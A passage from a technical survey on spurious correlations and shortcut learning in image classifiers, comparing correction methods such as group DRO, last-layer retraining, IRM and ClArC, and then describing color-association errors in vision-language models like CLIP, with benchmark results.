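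The simplest method gives more weight to errors on the rare groups. In the thousand digits, aligned examples outnumber conflict examples by 950 to 50, so each conflict example gets 19 times the weight of an aligned one. The color-only rule then has a weighted error of 50%, up from 5%, while the shape-only rule stays at 10%. Color carries no information about the label in the weighted data, so the best combined rule follows shape. *Balanced sampling* has the same effect. The program picks one of the four groups with equal probability, then picks an image from that group.

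Half of the total weight now rests on 50 images. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones. A large network can also fit the weighted data without using shape, by learning color and memorizing the 50 exceptions. Its loss on every training image is then close to zero, so multiplying the loss on the exceptions by 19 has almost no effect.

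*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it picks a group, computes the loss ℓ on an image from it, multiplies q_g by e^(ηℓ) for some step size η, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then corrects the network by an amount proportional to q_g. Suppose a color-following network has a loss of 2.5 on the two conflict groups and 0.3 on the two aligned ones, and η is 0.1. If those losses stayed the same, then after ten steps per group each conflict group would hold 45% of the weight and each aligned group 5%. The extra computing time is under 5%.

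On the digits, balanced sampling and group DRO both favor the shape rule, because shape is equally easy to read in every group. If the green zeros were harder to read, balanced sampling would keep their weight at a quarter, while group DRO would raise it. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem itself. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist.

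#### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the early evidence comes from two datasets. Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto water or land, has 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, so color is the intended cue and gender the unintended one. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 photographs.

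With ordinary settings, group DRO did no better than standard training on CelebA. Both fitted the training images almost perfectly but scored 41.1% on the worst group of test images. Sagawa and colleagues then made memorization harder, either by penalizing large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

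| Settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The settings that made group DRO work also made standard training worse. A network that can't memorize every training image will misclassify some of them, and under standard training those errors fall on the small groups because those groups contribute least to the average loss.

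Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test images. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 1, this would add 0.20 for the 25 green zeros and 0.05 for the 475 red zeros, so training would continue to focus on the green zeros until their loss was about 0.15 lower than that of the red zeros. On Waterbirds with the strong weight penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

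In a final comparison with a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for standard training, 88.0% for balanced sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from balancing alone. Group DRO's lead over balanced sampling is only 1.5 to 2 standard errors on each dataset, so it could be partly chance. The difference was much clearer on a text benchmark, where group DRO scored 11 points higher than standard training and balanced sampling scored slightly lower.

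#### Refitting the last layer

A network that classifies by color may still contain information about shape. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023), uses that information. The developer trains a network in the standard way, freezes all but the last layer, and refits that layer on a dataset with the same number of images from each group.

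The two-number network from the discussion of probes reduces each image to c for ink color and s for apparent shape, and after standard training its last layer computes 2.94c + 2.20s. In balanced data color does not predict the label, so a last layer refitted on that data computes 2.20s. Refitting is enough here because the network already computes s. If gradient starvation had kept it from learning a usable s, refitting the last layer could not have produced one.

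*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that the original experiments got results similar to group DRO's with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set. The balanced set should contain images the network hasn't trained on, because the network may already classify memorized images perfectly, which leaves almost no error for the refitting to correct. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set, so the thousand digits would provide only 25 images per group, or 100 in total.

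### Environments instead of groups

Sometimes nobody has recorded the cue, but the images come from identifiable sources, such as two hospitals or two schools. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method for this case. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) assumes that the unintended cue's relation to the label varies between sources, or *environments*, while the intended cue's relation stays the same. It looks for a representation Φ of the image such that a single classifier w is the best one in every environment:

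min over Φ and w of Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), provided that w minimizes R^e(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying w to the output of Φ. The exact problem is very hard to solve, so the researchers use an approximation called IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw)² ], evaluated at w = 1.

In this version, w is a single number that multiplies the network's output. If making the outputs larger or smaller would reduce the loss in one environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero, which adds to the penalty. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

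#### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a dataset of grayscale handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, and flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then colored each digit red or green so that color matched the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Because of the flipped labels, a rule based on shape alone can be expected to score at most 75% in any environment. A rule based on color alone scores 85% on average in training and 10% in the test.

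IRM can identify color as the unstable cue because the odds that red ink matches its label are 4 to 1 in one training environment and 9 to 1 in the other, so no single level of confidence is right for both. The odds for shape are 3 to 1 in both. A color rule with its confidence set to the average across the two environments has a mean loss of about 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the shape rule, so standard training selects the color rule. But the color rule's derivative is about 0.087 in one environment and −0.087 in the other, while the shape rule's is zero in both. λ has to be at least about 19 for the penalty to outweigh the color rule's lower loss.

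Minimizing the loss in the worse of the two environments would not have been enough, because color is still 80% accurate there and shape at most 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that such an objective protects against mixtures of the training environments but not against conditions outside their range.

The table shows the averages over ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
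|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape rule | 75% | 75% |

The standard network's 87.4% is higher than the 85% that the best possible rule would average on new images from the same environments, so the network had probably memorized some individual labels. Compared with the standard network, IRM was 17 points less accurate on the training environments and 50 points more accurate on the test environment, and it used no color labels. Removing the color from the images worked even better, but that requires knowing that color is the problem.

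#### Why the result does not carry over easily

Arjovsky and colleagues proved guarantees for linear models, which may require many environments to hold. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two environments were enough in this experiment. Later work found that the method's success depends on the setup. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested variants of Colored MNIST, including some in which color was the stable cue and the digit the unstable one. IRMv1 failed most clearly in those variants.

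*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used another colored version of MNIST, with two colors per label. It split the training data either into four environments, each with a fixed color for each label, or into two, with each label's colors in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than standard training with either split, while a grayscale baseline worked perfectly. If the two labels had no color in common, IRM's result is unsurprising, because color would identify the label perfectly in every environment and so would count as stable.

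IRM needs environments that differ in how well the cue predicts the label. Splitting the thousand digits into two environments at random wouldn't help, because color would agree with the label about 95% of the time in both. Shuffling images from several sources together erases the record of where each image came from, which could have been used to define suitable environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that this happened with MNIST, whose creators mixed digits from different groups of writers.

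### A cue that someone can point to

If a person can mark where the unintended cue lies, training can penalize the network for using that region. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). In simplified form, the loss is

cross-entropy + λ Σ_p (m_p g_p)²,

where m_p is 1 for pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and g_p is the gradient of the model's output with respect to pixel p. Like heatmaps, such a penalty suits the colored patches beside skin lesions but not the color of the ink.

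For color, a developer can penalize a direction in the network's internal values instead of a region of the image. Delzer and Bender describe a family of such methods called *class artifact compensation* (ClArC). One way to find the direction is to calculate

v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where a is the network's internal values for an image and q is the value of the cue. The images should all have the same label. In the two-number network, images of zeros give v = (1, 0), which is the color direction. Pooling zeros and ones gives (1, 0.72), because red digits usually also look like zeros. Penalizing that direction would suppress shape as well.

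One version, RR-ClArC, continues training with an added penalty on the square of the output's sensitivity to v. For the score 2.94c + 2.20s, that sensitivity is 2.94, and the penalty pushes it toward zero. Another version, P-ClArC, replaces the component along v with its average in images without the cue. The later layers may then need further training. For example, if green ink counts as the absence of the cue, every digit gets c = −1. The score becomes 2.20s − 2.94, which is negative for both shapes, so the classifier would label every digit a one.

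*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) augments the training set to counter whatever cue the classifier uses, without anyone having to name that cue beforehand. An image generator edits each training image slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the classifier relies on color, for example, the generator might turn a red zero green. The teacher would still call it a zero, and the green zero would join the training set with that label.

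A much smaller intervention is to edit a single layer after training. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start from an image that contains the cue and a cleaned copy. They change the weights W of one layer to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Here k* is the layer's input for the image with the cue, C summarizes the inputs the layer usually receives, and Λ is chosen so that the layer's output for k* matches its output for the cleaned copy. Dividing by C limits the effect on other inputs. The method picks the layer by calculating how much each layer contributes to the difference between the predictions for the two images. In the reported experiments, the method succeeded with as few as one cleaned image. It was also applied to skin photographs from the ISIC archive.

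This approach depends on the network already using relevant features to classify the cleaned image. That is plausible for a skin photograph with the patch removed. But the obvious cleaned copy of a green 0 is a red 0, which a network that relies on color classifies correctly because of its color. Teaching the layer to treat green ink as red would correct the errors on green 0s but cause the network to misclassify green 1s as 0s.

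### No information about the cue

When nobody knows which cue is at fault, an ordinary network's mistakes can help identify the images that need more weight. *Just train twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, JTT, that trains a first network briefly, lists the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those images. If the first network follows color alone, the list consists of the 50 conflict digits, and giving each a weight of 19 reproduces the balanced dataset without color labels.

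After long training, the first network may have memorized the conflict examples, which leaves the list of errors empty. If it has learned shape, its errors will mostly be illegible or mislabeled digits, and giving those extra weight can do harm. The developer therefore has to choose the length of the first training run and the extra weight carefully. JTT chooses them using a validation set with group labels.

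Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) replaces the list with continuous weights. In the version tested in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), each image gets a weight proportional to e^(−γp), adjusted for class size, where p is the probability the first network assigns to the correct label. AFR then refits only the last layer. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95.

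#### Learning both rules and choosing later

Another approach is to learn several rules and choose between them later. DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), attaches several output layers, or *heads*, to one network. All heads must fit the labeled training data, but their predictions on a second, unlabeled set of images should share as little mutual information as possible. The unlabeled set must therefore contain images in which the cues indicate different labels. On a balanced set of digits, the predictions of the color rule and the shape rule share no information, so those two rules would satisfy the objective.

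A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree. In balanced data, the shape rule is right in 90% of the cases where it disagrees with the color rule, so a majority of five labels would favor it with 99% probability. Labels from the original thousand images would usually favor the color rule instead, because color is right in most of the disagreements there.

#### Whitening the features

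Holstege and colleagues propose a correction that uses neither group labels nor a second training run. It applies to a *linear probe*, here a new last layer fitted to the outputs of a frozen network. Such a layer usually has a penalty on large weights, which favors features that vary a lot between images, since a small weight on a large signal is enough to change the score. In terms of the directions in which the features vary, the penalty is proportional to

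Σ_k v_k² / λ_k,

where v_k is the strength with which the classifier uses direction k after rescaling, and λ_k is the variance along it. Using a low-variance direction is therefore expensive. *Whitening* rescales the features so that all directions have a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, which makes every direction equally expensive.

The researchers prove that this removes the effect of scale in a simple model with one core cue, one spurious cue and many noise features. In their example, the core cue separates the classes almost perfectly. The spurious cue agrees with the label only 90% of the time, but its signal is five times as strong as the core cue's. When there are more noise features than images, the formula for very large datasets puts the core cue's contribution to the score at about 0.97 and the spurious cue's at about 0.02, however strong the spurious signal is.

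On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points over ten runs. It also produced a significant gain on CelebA, but not on the text benchmark. Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved both methods on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA. Whitening can inflate noise when the number of features is close to the number of images, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of the variances.

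Whitening corrects for availability but not for predictivity. Without a weight penalty, the best fit to the two-number digit features is 2.94c + 2.20s both before and after whitening, with the larger weight on color because color is the better predictor. Holstege and colleagues also acknowledge that their method relies on the assumption that high-variance features are spurious. A classifier that grades the ripeness of bananas may well need the feature with the highest variance.

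### A comparison with very few conflict examples

The smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and over a thousand in CelebA. Delzer and Bender tested five of these methods on smaller datasets, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They used images of squares on backgrounds of varying brightness, labeled by the brightness of the square, smiling faces with a watermark of varying opacity, and CelebA's blond hair and gender. They also used microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth, and tissue images from two hospitals in Camelyon17. One hospital's images were pinker and the other's more purple, and color was associated with cancer.

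Every dataset except the follicle one had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the first version, the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time, which produced two conflict groups. In the second, the cue varied freely in one class and almost never varied in the other, which produced one conflict group. Each conflict group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The smallest group in the follicle dataset had 93 training images.

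The table shows accuracy with correct group labels. The first two columns are averages over the nine datasets, and the last two give the mean accuracy over the four groups in the tissue images.

| Method | All datasets, mean of groups | All datasets, worst group | Tissue, two conflict groups | Tissue, one conflict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 55.3% | 75.4% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 63.2% | 81.8% |
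| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 78.7% | 75.4% |

CFKD had the best mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but its lead is hard to interpret. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data for the same task, rather than a human expert, so CFKD drew on information from many more conflict examples than the other methods did. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD.

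The comparison put DFR and group DRO at a disadvantage in other ways. DFR had to reuse training images, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly before refitting began. On the follicles, the refitting set was larger and the network initially classified 82% of it correctly. There, DFR raised the mean group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already finished standard training, although developers normally use it from the start.

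DFR, group DRO and P-ClArC raised mean group accuracy in both versions of the tissue data, where the misleading cue was stain color. RR-ClArC and CFKD, the two methods with the best overall averages, did not. RR-ClArC raised it by 26 points in one version and slightly lowered it in the other. CFKD also failed in that second version, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not tell why, because judging the edited tissue images takes expertise in pathology.

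The methods also differed in how much computation they needed. DFR and P-ClArC took a few minutes at most. Group DRO often needed hundreds of passes through the data, and RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200, along with an extensive search for good settings. CFKD needed the most computation because it had to generate four edited versions of every image.

#### Finding the groups automatically

Since real datasets often lack group labels, Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. It produced usable labels on only five of the nine datasets, and automatic clustering almost never worked, so a person usually had to outline the clusters by hand. On the smiling faces, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one conflict group belonged there.

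On one version of the tissue data, SpRAy did not detect the color difference. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across them and happened to be in the same class, and its clusters separated those images from the others. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels, its accuracy on the follicles fell to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

### Choosing among corrected models

Every method in this section has settings to choose, such as the weight penalty in group DRO or λ in IRM. Choosing them by accuracy on matched data is a mistake here too, because it favors networks that still rely on color. The validation set needs conflict examples, and the developer has to measure accuracy on them separately or give them extra weight.

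A few conflict examples are enough to detect a complete failure. The color-only rule gets every conflict example wrong, while the shape-only rule gets two out of two right 81% of the time. Distinguishing a network with 85% accuracy on conflict examples from one with 90% takes about 350 examples per network for the gap to be twice its standard error.

In Delzer and Bender's blond-hair task with one conflict group, that group had two validation images. Validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC made its correction in the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when the correction was in the sixth. Searching more settings makes choosing the wrong one more likely. A network that classifies only 30% of a conflict group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. Among 50 such networks that err independently, at least one will almost certainly get both right. Delzer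 and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results partly because it had fewer settings to search.

With so few conflict examples, comparing a small number of settings chosen in advance is safer than running a large search. Collecting more conflict examples is better still, and some should go to validation even though training also needs them.

### When the cues never disagree

Suppose every 0 in the training set is red, every 1 is green and every shape is perfectly legible. One developer wants to classify the images by shape, and another by ink color. Their images and labels are identical, so any training method that uses nothing else will give them the same classifier, apart from random variation. On conflict examples (green 0s and red 1s), every answer that is correct for one developer is incorrect for the other, so the classifier's accuracy averaged over the two developers is exactly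 50%, whatever the method.

This limit affects the methods above in different ways. Reweighting and group DRO have no conflict examples to upweight, and DFR can't build a balanced set without them. IRM can't exclude color, because color is perfectly stable in every environment. JTT's first network makes no errors, so there are none to upweight. Whitening can't separate two cues that always vary together, so in the earlier two-weight model color would still supply 90% of the score. DivDis may find both rules if it has unlabeled conflict images, but it needs labels for some of those images to choose between the rules.

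Some methods still work with empty groups because a person supplies the missing information. CFKD can create green zeros for the teacher to judge. A person can also mask the colored patches to make the network ignore them, even though the ISIC archive has no malignant lesion beside a patch. ClArC needs at least one label that occurs both with and without the cue, which is true of the benign skin lesions but not of the perfectly separated digits.

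When classifying by color and classifying by shape fit the data equally well, a preference for complex cues over simple ones can also select shape. This helps only if the developer wants the classifier to use shape, and the data can't show whether that is the goal. If the shapes are perfectly legible and there are no labeling errors, one labeled example in which the cues conflict, such as a green zero, is enough to choose between the two rules.

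## Color associations in vision-language models

Many people now classify images with a model they can't retrain or inspect. A *vision-language model* learns from images paired with text, and its user can describe the possible labels in words without supplying labeled examples.

CLIP, which came closest to people in the suppression tests, has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. *Contrastive training* adjusts both encoders so that an image's list resembles that of its own caption more than those of other captions. To classify an image I, the user writes one sentence T for each label, such as "a photo of a zero", and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity:

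s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖).

This is *zero-shot* classification, because the model gets no examples of the task. Generative vision-language models, such as GPT-5, instead pass the image encoder's output to a language model, which writes an answer.

A zero-shot model isn't trained on the labels of the dataset it classifies, so if red ink correlates with zeros in a set of digits, the model can't learn that from the labels. Its color errors come from associations learned in earlier training, such as yellow with lemons. The user can't audit that training data, and the same association can affect many tasks. In vision-language models, color is also often the cue the model is meant to use, and the shortcut may be the object's name, a neighboring object or a written word.

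### The lemon beside the eggplant

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, made 494 images by placing photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side. They asked CLIP to choose the color of one of them from five options. CLIP was almost perfect on single objects but did worse than chance (20%) on pairs. In about 80% of cases it chose the color of the other object, for example calling a lemon purple when it was beside an eggplant.

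The researchers call this *concept association bias*. They suggest that CLIP treats an image as a bag of concepts, without recording which color belongs to which object. The word "lemon" already accounts for both the lemon and its yellow, so "purple" helps account for the eggplant.

A small calculation with four concept vectors, each of length 1, shows how this could work. The dot product is 0.5 for lemon and yellow, 0.5 for eggplant and purple, and zero for all other pairs. The image vector is the sum of all four concept vectors, and each sentence vector is the sum of its two. The image's dot product with "yellow lemon" and with "purple lemon" is 3 in both cases. But the vector for "yellow lemon" is longer (√3 against √2) because its two concepts overlap, so its cosine similarity with the image is 0.71, compared with 0.87 for "purple lemon".

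If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, "red lemon" and "green lemon" both score 0.71. CLIP behaved much like this on generated images of fruit in unnatural colors, choosing each of the two visible colors about equally often. Recoloring the original photographs gave a similar pattern, so the change did not come from using generated images.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, July 2026) compares OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with a *diffusion classifier*, which uses an image generator, here Stable Diffusion 2. The classifier adds noise to the image, has the generator predict that noise once for each candidate sentence, and picks the sentence that gives the smallest error. Both models have the same text encoder.

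| Fruit colors | Model | One object, correct | Two objects, correct | Two objects, other object's color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | OpenCLIP | 95.8% | 11.2% | 86.7% |
| Natural | Diffusion classifier | 77.6% | 21.2% | 64.0% |
| Unnatural | OpenCLIP | 100% | 61.9% | 36.1% |
| Unnatural | Diffusion classifier | 100% | 61.5% | 33.9% |

With unnatural colors, the systematic swap mostly disappeared, though both models still got more than a third of the pairs wrong. The diffusion classifier was less biased on natural fruit, but when its answer was one of the two visible colors, it was still wrong three times out of four. It also depended more on the background. A background in a conflicting color lowered its accuracy on photographs from 91.4% to 76.8%, and OpenCLIP's from 97.5% to 92.0%.

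The bias also affects CLIP's answers about ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on color questions from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about images, and attributed roughly half to the bias. They found almost no bias in OFA, a model trained only to generate text one piece at a time, and suggest that contrastive training causes it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the models also differ in other ways.

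### Colored words that change a judgment

Color can also change how a model judges a text. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (August 2026), Ide, Yamada and colleagues generated 100 short sentences that mixed positive and negative words and rendered each as a black-on-white image. They recolored either the positive or the negative words in one of six hues at one of three strengths. Including the all-black version, there were 37 conditions.

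Four models labeled each sentence positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The table shows the largest changes in average score compared with black text.

| Model | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 |

A rise of 0.42 is equivalent to 42 of the 100 sentences moving up by one label. Qwen2-VL's score rose most when the positive words were green or blue and fell most when the negative words were red. The LLaVA models' scores hardly changed. All four models are small open models from 2024. These results are the extremes of 36 color conditions, so a typical color had less effect.

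The extremes may be due to emphasis rather than the meaning of the color. A colored word stands out from black text, so emphasizing the negative words in any color might lower the score. The researchers tested the meaning of color separately by measuring how hue moved CLIP's representation of single words between "good" and "bad". Green moved it toward "good" and blue moved it toward "bad", but only the effect of green fits the Qwen2-VL result.

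The effect also depended on the length of the text. In longer passages with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other, Qwen2-VL always followed the second half, and color made no difference. IDEFICS2 followed the first half in 93% of cases, but its average score varied by 0.78 between colors.

### Color words in the wrong ink

In the Stroop task from psychology, people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Teker, Xiao and colleagues gave this task to models in October 2026 (*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*). Their 100 images showed each of ten color words in each of ten inks, so word and ink conflicted in 90 of them.

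On those 90, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink 20.0%. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, scored 100% and 5.6%. When the researchers replaced the words with scrambled letters, CLIP named the ink correctly about 78% of the time. But when they printed the made-up word "zarp" and added it to the list of possible colors, CLIP chose "zarp" for every image. A written word can therefore determine CLIP's answer by matching a candidate sentence, even if the word means nothing.

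The word is more available to CLIP than the ink color, in the sense used for the digits. The researchers tested this by editing CLIP's internal values. Shifting the values from one word toward another changed the preferred sentence in every case, while shifting them from one ink color toward another changed it in 37% of cases. The researchers say the method may underestimate the effect for color if CLIP spreads color information more widely.

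They also asked six generative models, "What color is the word in this image?" Kosmos-2 never gave the ink color alone, and LLaVA did so in 54.4% of conflict images. The question is deliberately ambiguous, so an answer that names the written color isn't clearly wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B still made many errors with clearer instructions, scoring 60.0% when asked for the ink color of the text and 31.1% when a longer instruction also told it to ignore the written word.

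### The same color on a different object

Models also name the same color differently depending on the object that has it. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, asked open models to name 957 colors, first as plain squares and then on computer-rendered objects. Qwen2.5 used one of 21 common color terms in 55% of its answers for the squares and 90% for the objects. InternVL3 added a modifier such as "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers for sofas but only 6.4% for cubes.

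Part of the change between squares and objects may come from shading, which gives a rendered object several slightly different colors. The sofa and the cube are both rendered, so the difference between them probably comes from the object itself, including its shape and how light falls on it. These differences are mostly in the color names the model uses. A model that calls one light-blue object "blue" and another "light blue" is not wrong, so users should merge such names into broad categories before comparing answers.

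### Misleading context in ordinary photographs

Most of the tests so far use artificial images. *SpuriVerse*, which Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, starts from real photographs whose context suggests a wrong answer. In one, a person's umbrella suggests rain, although the picture shows sunlight. Few of its cases concern color, but it tests remedies that might also work for color associations.

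The researchers began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

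The 15 models tested scored between 15.3% (GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6) and 37.9% (Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-32B) on the 124 original photographs, all below the 40.7% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27.4%. On the generated images with the misleading feature, o4-mini did best, with 51.5%. On other questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

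GPT-4o scored low largely because the benchmark consists of questions it had gotten wrong. The other models' results are better evidence that models share these errors. Newer models have since replaced all 15 tested.

Fine-tuning two models on generated images for most of the 124 cases helped them on cases they had not seen.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen misleading photographs | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen misleading photographs | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
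|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and consider the whole scene. The models may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which is always wrong in SpuriVerse but usually right elsewhere. The loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions is consistent with both explanations.

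### Results for newer models

Newer models still make some of these errors. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) took black-and-white line drawings of objects with a typical color, colored in between 0% and 100% of each object, and asked what color the object was. When the drawing had no color, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named one in 15–25% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and neither did any of the 173 people who took the test.

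When a fifth of an object was filled in its typical color, all five models gave that color for most objects, whereas people answered "white" about 70% of the time. For simple shapes, which have no typical color, the models' answers were close to people's. The models also accurately estimated how much of an object was colored, so poor perception does not explain the difference.

Other recent results vary widely. In one task from *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026), models identify a color bias from four options. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 92% and 100%, while two smaller Qwen models kept answering "warm" and scored 25%, which is chance. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models scored only about 30% on objects in counterintuitive colors, but the test included older models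 such as Llama-3.2-11B. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) found that the visible color of a recolored object often overrides the color a model has memorized. Users therefore have to test their particular model on the kind of question they plan to ask.

### What a user can do without retraining

#### Recolor the input

The user can start by asking the same question about the original image, a recolored version and a gray one. The answer should stay the same when the question is what the object is, but should change to match the picture when the question is what color the object has there. A model that calls a blue strawberry red is relying on the color strawberries usually have instead of the color in the picture. Nemitz and colleagues' drawings show that this kind of test can expose errors even in fairly recent models.

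Changing the input can sometimes also prevent the error. CLIP-type models are nearly perfect when an image shows one fruit and mostly wrong when it shows two, so cropping the image to the object in question should remove most of the swaps. The test images were unusually easy to crop because they were single-object pictures placed side by side, and overlapping objects would be harder.

Ide and colleagues recommend standardizing the appearance of text before the model sees it, and checking the model's answer against one based on text extracted by character-recognition software. Redrawing every word in black removes the differences in color. The researchers did not test whether either safeguard makes the judgments more accurate.

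#### Ask about the object and the color separately

A user can ask a vision-language model what an object is, what color it has in the picture and what color it usually has. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used the last two questions on 469 recolored objects. Its analysis covers only cases in which the model answered one question with the visible color and the other with the usual color, so it shows that the questions can separate the color in the picture from the color the model associates with the object, but not how often they do.

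Asking separately about an object and its color is a more reliable way to locate an error than to prevent one. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) tested three models on gray pictures of objects. The models named the object correctly 53–61% of the time but gave the visible color, gray, only 15–23% of the time. A user who asked only about color would not know whether the model had failed to recognize the object.

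*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) provides the best evidence that splitting a question improves the answer. A fine-tuned model had to name the most common colors in objects made of blocks. It was right 35.0% of the time when asked directly, and 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own earlier count of the blocks of each color as text, without the images. The test covered one model and one task, but the gain was large, and the method needs only a second question.

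A model can answer part of a question about a picture correctly and still get the final answer wrong. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models complete sentences about pictures, such as one of women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. When four models kept the wrong word that the sentence alone suggested, such as "volleyball" for the women, they still confirmed 64–93% of the time that the correct activity or object was present. But in those same cases they rejected misleading statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16–30% of the time.

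A tendency to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern, because the correct answer is "yes" to the questions about presence and "no" to the misleading statements. Open questions, such as "What color is the lemon?", avoid this problem. It is also safer for the user to combine the partial answers, or to pass them to the model as text, than to ask the full question about the image again.

#### Compare phrasings

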